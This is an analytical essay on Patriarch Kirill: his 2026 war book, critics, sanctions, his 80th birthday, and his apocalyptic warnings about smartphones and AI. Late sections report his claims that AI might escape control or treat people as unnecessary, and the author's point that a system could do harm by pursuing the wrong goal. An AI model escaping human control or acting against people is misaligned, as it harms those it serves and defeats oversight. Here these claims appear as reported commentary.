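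In the summer of 2026 the Patriarchate's publishing house released *War. Beyond Visible Causes and Effects*, a collection of his speeches and sermons since 2022. The Orthodox outlet Radonezh announced its release on 29 July, though several accounts date it to August. Hinz's *Kyrill I. schwört Russland mit Buch auf Sieg im Ukraine-Krieg ein* lists chapters on "the redeeming meaning of war" and "the racial aspect of war", and a final chapter called "The holy war". According to the publisher, God decides the outcome of war, and the side that stands with the light wins. The English version of the publisher's summary, given in Catholic Culture's *Patriarch Kirill, in new book, calls on Russians not to shirk ‘duty’*, says that Russians must not shirk "their historical duty to be victors".

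Much of the book's argument already existed by the end of 2022, but the book's tone is more confident. In September 2022 Kirill still mourned a war between brothers and wanted it to end soon, whereas the publisher's summary of the book describes victory as an obligation to God.

### What other Christians replied

On 13 March 2022 a group of Orthodox theologians published a declaration rejecting the "Russian world" as a heresy, and more than a thousand others later signed it. Their main ground was ethnophyletism, the organising of the church around a nation, which a council in Constantinople had condemned in 1872. Kirill has a partial answer, since he sees Russia as a country of many peoples. In the trailer for a birthday film about him, Zwahlen reports, he says that a hard and unforgiving Orthodoxy could never have produced such a state. He can also point out that Bartholomew himself gave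 Ukraine a national church. But neither point explains why Ukrainians who do not want to belong to the Russian world should have to.

His promise to soldiers is harder to defend from Orthodox tradition. In the fourth century, St Basil advised men who had killed in war to abstain from communion for three years. In the tenth, the Byzantine emperor Nikephoros Phokas asked the church to honour fallen soldiers as martyrs, and the patriarch refused, citing Basil. Kirill can appeal to Christ's words about laying down one's life for one's friends, and he spoke of men dying, not killing, but a soldier sent into another country is likely to do both.

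In Vilnius in March 2023, Bartholomew said that Russia's church and state leaders had cooperated in the crime of aggression and shared the blame for what followed, including the abduction of Ukrainian children.

The World Council of Churches kept the Russian church as a member despite calls to suspend it. The council's 2022 assembly in Karlsruhe condemned the invasion as illegal and unjustifiable, and rejected the use of religious language to support it. When the council's general secretary visited Moscow in May 2023, Kirill told him that by "holy war" he meant a spiritual struggle, not the fighting in Ukraine. Ten months later the People's Council called the invasion a holy war, and the World Council publicly pointed out the contradiction.

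Some of the sharpest criticism of the book came from a former supporter, the deacon Andrei Kuraev, who now lives in exile in the Czech Republic. He wrote on his blog that parts of it reminded him of the Nazi party press. Sviatoslav Shevchuk, head of the Ukrainian Greek Catholic Church, accused Kirill of preaching a God who blesses war.

Regina Elsner, a theologian in Münster whom Hinz interviewed, raises probably the most useful objection. If the real causes of the war are invisible, and only the church can interpret them, then ordinary arguments about deaths, ruined cities or money become irrelevant. But Kirill's reasoning does depend on an ordinary question of fact, whether Russia was defending itself. Russia invaded a neighbour that had not attacked it. Someone could share all his views on sexual morality and still see no justification in them for the invasion.

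### What the war cost the church

In Ukraine, Kirill lost most of the authority he had spent years protecting. On the first day of the invasion, Metropolitan Onufriy, who led the Ukrainian branch of Kirill's church, called it a repetition of the sin of Cain. Many of the branch's dioceses soon stopped praying for Kirill as their patriarch. On 27 May 2022 a council in Kyiv rejected his position on the war and removed references to Moscow from the branch's statute. The Ukrainian authorities doubted that the separation was complete, and a law of August 2024 allowed courts to ban religious organisations that kept their ties to Moscow.

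In March 2022, nearly 300 Russian Orthodox priests and deacons signed an appeal to stop the "fratricidal war". The Patriarchate then made the prayer for victory a test of obedience. According to *Herzloser Hirte*, Kirill punished even priests who had only replaced the word "victory" with "peace". Some lost their priesthood, and dozens of others left Russia. Valerian Dunin-Barkowski, a priest in Düsseldorf who helps dismissed clergy, estimates that about 20 per cent of priests in Russia actively support the war and 20 to 30 per cent oppose it. His figures are a guess made from exile, and they would be hard to check with a survey because priests risk their posts by answering.

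Kirill has shown no regret about the priests who left. On 28 July, the anniversary of the baptism of Rus, he said he was glad that those who "were with us but did not belong to us" had gone, according to Kathpress' *Patriarch Kyrill I. lästert über Kriegsgegner* (2026). The phrase echoes the First Letter of John, where it describes "antichrists" who had left the community.

### Sanctions

Britain and Canada sanctioned Kirill in 2022, and the Czech Republic followed in 2023. The European Union has not, because all its governments must agree. The European Commission included him in its proposed sixth package of sanctions in May 2022. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, objected on grounds of religious freedom, and the other governments dropped Kirill's name to save the rest of the package.

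The Commission tried again to sanction Kirill in the 21st package in 2026, and this time Bulgaria objected. Європейська правда's *Болгарський премʼєр не підтримує 21-й пакет санкцій ЄС проти РФ* (June 2026) reports that the prime minister opposed the package because some measures put Bulgaria's economy at risk and because it listed Kirill. By 13 July the negotiators had removed Kirill and Vagit Alekperov, the founder of the oil company Lukoil, as Euronews reported in *EU fails again to sanction Patriarch Kirill as Bulgaria slaps veto* (2026). The EU adopted the package without them on 23 July. Press reports differ on the number of attempts, probably because some count names that circulated only in drafts. The attempts of 2022 and 2026 are the clearest.

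Bulgaria's foreign minister argued in Euronews' *Sanctions should be ‘economic’ not ‘symbolic’, Bulgarian FM says* (2026) that sanctioning Kirill risked feeding hostility to the EU. Elsner, by contrast, thinks sanctions are overdue because his authority has mobilised thousands of people and prevented effective opposition inside the church. An asset freeze would probably have little effect on Kirill, whose office and income are in Russia. A travel ban could matter more to him as a former church diplomat, though few European churches would now invite him.

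On 23 November 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed a 22nd package of EU sanctions on Russia. The Sofia Globe's *VDL presents proposed 22nd package of EU sanctions on Russia* (2026) lists the main targets as banks, crypto platforms, visas, and Russian participation in sports and cultural events.

### The eightieth birthday

Kirill turned 80 on 20 November 2026 and celebrated the liturgy in the Cathedral of Christ the Saviour. According to Коммерсантъ's *Патриарх отметил свое 80-летие* (2026), the heads of four other Orthodox churches served with him: John X of Antioch, Theophilos III of Jerusalem, Porfirije of Serbia and Rostislav of the Czech Lands and Slovakia. The Georgian, Albanian and Macedonian churches sent representatives, and Sputnik's *Patriarch Kirill Calls Churh-State Relations in Russia Best in History* (2026) adds the Bulgarian church. Neither article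 lists guests from Constantinople, Alexandria, Greece or Cyprus, the churches whose leaders recognised Ukraine's independent church. Romania and Poland are also missing, although they have not recognised it.

The Russian state was much better represented. Putin awarded Kirill a State Prize for humanitarian work. Sergei Kirienko, a senior Kremlin official, thanked him for thousands of restored churches, especially those in the Donbas and "Novorossiya", a Russian nationalist name for southern and eastern Ukraine. The day before, Kirill had given a first-class church order to Alexander Bortnikov, director of the FSB, the KGB's main successor. According to Radonezh, the well-wishers at another reception on 23 November included Medvedev, Alekperov, the secretary of the Security Council and the head of the Constitutional Court.

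After the birthday liturgy Kirill said that the present period, "if assessed objectively", was the best in Russian history for relations between church and state. He compared it with the nineteenth century, when the public and the intellectuals had not always supported the church. The comparison is fair in one respect, because the tsars then ran the church through a government official and allowed it no patriarch, while Kirill has his own office, a loyal hierarchy and easy access to the president. But priests now have to choose between praying for victory over other members of their own church and losing their parish, a choice priests in the nineteenth century did not face.

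## How do his warnings about technology fit his politics and theology?

The church's official view of science is friendlier than Kirill's best-known remarks about technology suggest. In the *Basis of the Social Concept*, the 2000 teaching document whose drafting he directed, the bishops credit Christianity with helping natural science begin by teaching people to stop treating nature as divine. They object to the modern principle that research need not respect any moral or religious limits. Without such limits, they argue, science ends up serving pride and the desire for comfort.

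In an address on 25 June 2025, Kirill, who once planned to take a physics degree, said that the church had never rejected scientific and technical progress as such. He was speaking to the Supreme Church Council, which consists mainly of the heads of the Patriarchate's departments. According to the Patriarchate's text, he added that an irrational fear of the future was alien to church tradition, and later warned of the era of the Antichrist.

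### Smartphones and the Antichrist

In Christian teaching, the Antichrist is the deceiver who rules the world shortly before its end. Many Christians identify him with a beast in the Book of Revelation that lets nobody buy or sell without its mark. Some believers have therefore looked for the mark in new kinds of identity numbers and electronic documents.

Kirill connected the Antichrist with phones in an interview that state television broadcast on Orthodox Christmas, 7 January 2019. The Moscow Times' *Russian Patriarch Warns ‘Antichrist’ Will Control Humans Through Gadgets* (2019) reports that he did not entirely oppose gadgets but warned against "falling into slavery" to smartphones. He said that outside forces could control users by collecting data on their location, interests and fears. "Control from a single point is a harbinger of the coming of the Antichrist," he said. He described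 the Antichrist as a person at the head of the world wide web who would control the whole human race. He concluded that the world should have no single centre of control, to avoid bringing the apocalypse closer.

Kirill's worry about data is common, even among people who are not religious. His argument about a single centre concerns power, regardless of who holds it. He named no country or company in the remarks that The Moscow Times quotes. His reasoning would apply as much to a Russian security service that held the data as to an American technology firm, although he does not seem to have applied it to the Russian state. The interview is therefore weak evidence that he was mainly attacking Western-run networks, even if some viewers of state television took it that way.

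He returned to the subject in October 2022, in a speech to the World Russian People's Council printed in *Миссия Церкви в современном мире* (2025), a volume of his collected works. He listed systems capable of total control over people among the dangers of the age, along with pollution, new infections and immersion in a virtual world, and treated these as side effects of technical progress. He was harsher about transhumanism, the movement to remake human nature with technology, and said its supporters were aggressively forcing it on people. He then turned to Western secularism, which he called atheism under another name. In this passage he disagrees with the West about what a human being is, rather than about who owns the networks.

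### The answer in St Petersburg

Kirill made his best-known remark about AI at a culture forum in St Petersburg on 11 September 2024, outside his speech. According to the Moscow Patriarchate's *Le patriarche Cyrille intervient au X forum international des cultures unies* (2024), he lectured on the forum's theme, "sovereignty or globalism", and then took questions from the audience. Caprio (2024), in *Kirill*, describes a lecture about values, education and the "de-culturisation" of the world that used the opening of the Paris Olympics as an example of Western decline. Caprio's account does not mention AI.

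Artificial intelligence came up in the questions, and Orthodoxia News Agency, a Greek church news site, quotes Kirill's answer at length. He began cautiously, saying that people did not yet fully understand the subject. He mentioned horror stories, some of them on film, in which AI takes power over all humanity, and said nobody knew how close these were to reality.

He then made the statement that produced the headlines. RT's *Russian Church warns of ‘Apocalypse’* quotes him as saying that if humanity loses religious faith, particularly while technologies linked to AI are growing, "then we are truly entering the era of the Apocalypse". In his account, the loss of faith brings on the apocalypse and the growth of AI makes that loss more dangerous, but he did not say that AI would cause the end of the world by itself.

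But in the same answer he said unconditionally that "we are approaching an apocalyptic time". The two statements are consistent only if he thinks people are already losing their faith. He then defined the apocalypse as a worldwide catastrophe that can happen only when people abandon God and the moral law. If faith grew along with technology, he said, people would be able to program AI properly. He then praised Putin, asking whether it was not a miracle of God that Russia had a believing Orthodox president in such difficult times.

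### What he has added since

Kirill made his fullest argument about AI in his June 2025 address, and it differs from the one he made in 2019. Introducing a report on AI by the head of the church's bioethics commission, he said that many people already preferred communicating with a machine to talking with a person, and that some used AI as a personal psychologist. He conceded that the machine could be quicker and more effective, and sometimes had more to say. But he argued that society depends on contact between people, and that those who lose the ability to communicate with one another also lose the ability to love, forgive and feel compassion. He warned that humanity would then be unable to tell good from evil and would accept a villain as a great leader and teacher, and that the Antichrist could come in this way.

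No central controller appears in this version. The damage happens to the users, and the Antichrist takes advantage of it afterwards. It is also closer to traditional teaching than the 2019 interview, since in the New Testament the Antichrist succeeds by deceiving people. The weak step is the one from loneliness to moral blindness. People who confide in a chatbot may become worse company without losing their sense of right and wrong, and the Orthodox Church has long honoured hermits who avoided human company altogether. (Kirill could reply that hermits withdrew in order to pray, but that would make the purpose of the solitude matter more than the lack of contact.)

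At the church's annual education conference in the Kremlin on 27 January 2026, Kirill warned about AI without relying on the Antichrist. Orthodoxia News Agency quotes him as saying that the unchecked spread of AI in schools could weaken natural intelligence. He complained of neural networks that offer to do children's homework or even take their exams, and said that no network could replace live contact between teacher and pupil. He also said that there should be no dividing line between tradition and newer information technologies. Kirill is a former seminary rector, but his advice here is practical, and a parent with no interest in theology could accept most of it.

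Ten months later he was much more alarmed. On 26 November 2026 he told the World Russian People's Council that the prophecies of the apocalypse seemed closer than ever to being fulfilled. Vesti, the state broadcaster's news site, reports that he thought scientists who develop neural networks had serious reasons for warning that AI might escape control. He also passed on the view that AI might decide people were an unnecessary link in the "production chain". It is unclear from that phrase whether he meant mass unemployment or something worse.

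Kirill said that people can still be stronger than AI in will and morality, and that only faith in God gives them a chance of keeping these qualities. According to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva, he explained that a world of unlimited consumption and pleasure reduces both will and morality to nothing. He called AI a force mightier than nuclear weapons and said that God would give Christians the task of taming it. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reports that he presented Russia as the alternative to the "civilisation of consumption". It compares his speech with the first encyclical of Pope Leo XIV, who also made AI a central concern. Leo wrote about unemployment and the concentration of wealth, and called for oversight. The reported parts of Kirill's speech contain no comparable proposal for companies or governments.

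### Russia as the restrainer

Kirill had already given Russia a special place in the last days. St Paul writes in his Second Letter to the Thessalonians that a "man of lawlessness" will appear before Christ returns, but that something or someone is holding this man back for now. Theologians call this restrainer the katechon, from the Greek. Paul does not identify it, and Christians have disagreed ever since about what it is.

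The historian Maureen Perrie traces how Kirill changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about the identity of the restrainer that holds back the Antichrist within a few months of the invasion of Ukraine. In a sermon on 7 April 2022, he mentioned the view that the restrainer was the Roman Empire but preferred the view that it was the church, which he extended to include pious people of all times and countries. On 20 November, at a reception for his 76th birthday, he said that the restrainer was Russia, that all the forces of the Antichrist would therefore turn against it, and that the church had to join the country's struggle against "global evil".

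Under the April version, a pious Ukrainian or American could also help restrain evil. The November version ties that role to a state and makes the state's enemies servants of the Antichrist, whatever their reasons for opposing it. Perrie sees this as a move towards more open nationalism. She notes that the idea of Russia as katechon was already fashionable among far-right and ultra-Orthodox groups, so Kirill must have known how it would sound. The idea also suits a country at war better than most talk of the end times, because it gives people something to defend.

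Flogaus (2025), in *Holy Rus’ and Holy War*, traces Kirill's language about Russia's mission to the state ideology of the sixteenth century. The People's Council took up this language in its "holy war" declaration.

His AI speech of November 2026 follows a similar pattern, in which a dangerous power threatens the world, a believing people can hold it back, and Russia has a special part in doing so. In the Russian text that Kommersant quotes, his verb for keeping AI under human control, *uderzhat*, shares a root with the Russian word for the restrainer. The verb is common, so the resemblance may be accidental, but an audience at the People's Council would probably have noticed it.

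### How literally to take him

Kirill has seen signs of the end in many other things. In July 2013 he called other countries' legal recognition of same-sex marriage a dangerous apocalyptic symptom. In November 2017 he told worshippers in Moscow that the end was "already visible to the naked eye", according to The Moscow Times' *Head of Russian Orthodox Church Warns of the ‘End of History’* (2017). He wanted healthy forces to rally, and said it was no time to "rock the boat of human passions". Since then he has also named data collection, Russia's enemies and AI as signs.

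Kirill sees signs of the apocalypse in so many different things that he is probably not making a forecast about any one of them. He explains them all as symptoms of people abandoning God. That makes his position consistent, but a listener learns very little about AI in particular from his use of the word "apocalypse". He can believe literally in a last day and an Antichrist, as Orthodox Christians do, and still invoke both mainly to call people back to church.

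His warnings about technology are hardest to reconcile with his statements on nuclear weapons. In October 2022, in the speech in which he attacked transhumanism, he spoke of the global danger of a nuclear catastrophe. A year later he awarded a church order to the head of Russia's nuclear research centre in Sarov. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Hallowed be thy bomb* (2023) reports that he said on that occasion that Russia had remained "independent and free" only because it had nuclear weapons. On 28 November 2024 he told the People's Council that Christians do not fear the so-called end of the world, because they are waiting for Christ to come and destroy evil.

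Kirill called alarm about nuclear war spiritually harmful, eleven weeks after he had himself warned of an apocalyptic time. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Patriarch Kirill dismisses nuclear fears* (2024) describes him as blaming Russia's enemies for spreading the alarm. In the longer quotation in The New Times' *Patriarch Kirill stated that Christians are not afraid* (2024), he says "the enemy of the human race", a traditional name for the devil, sows anxiety to paralyse people's will. He also said that frightened people are easier to manipulate.

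Politics explains better than theology why Kirill was more alarmed by machines than by nuclear bombs. The bombs he was defending belonged to Russia, and fear of them was inconvenient for a government at war. His position does have a respectable theological defence. Christ told his followers not to fear those who kill the body but cannot kill the soul, so a Christian might reasonably fear a machine that corrupts people more than a bomb that kills them. But in St Petersburg Kirill had defined the apocalypse as a worldwide catastrophe, and a nuclear war would certainly be one.

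Politics does not explain everything he says about technology, though. His remarks about homework, lonely people and phone addiction are specific, and they would make sense from a bishop in any country. His politics matter more when he proposes a remedy, because he tends to move from the need for faith to the merits of Russia or its president. He also seems comfortable with Russian AI. He recently spent much of a meeting discussing the subject with German Gref, the head of Sber, a state-controlled bank and one of the country's main AI developers.

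### What he says about AI itself

Kirill makes few technical claims. In RT's paraphrase, he warned in 2024 of a real danger if AI became able to improve itself. According to a summary based on RIA Novosti, he said AI would be comparable to an atomic bomb if people failed to grow morally. In 2026 he relied on the scientists' alarm, and in the published extracts he did not explain how a system might escape control.

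Kirill's most nearly technical claim is that people have an advantage over AI in will and morality. Even if that is true, it does not answer the scientists he cites, because a system with no will of its own in the religious sense could still cause great harm by efficiently pursuing the wrong goal. He also proposes that faith would help people program AI properly. An engineer's faith may affect what the engineer wants a system to do, but it cannot show whether the system will do it.

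He may understand more than he says in public. His spokesman, Vladimir Legoyda, told the news agency TASS that the patriarch's grasp of the finer points had surprised Gref and a colleague, Kommersant reported on 29 November 2026. But Legoyda works for Kirill, was passing on compliments from a private meeting, and gave no example of what the patriarch had said.
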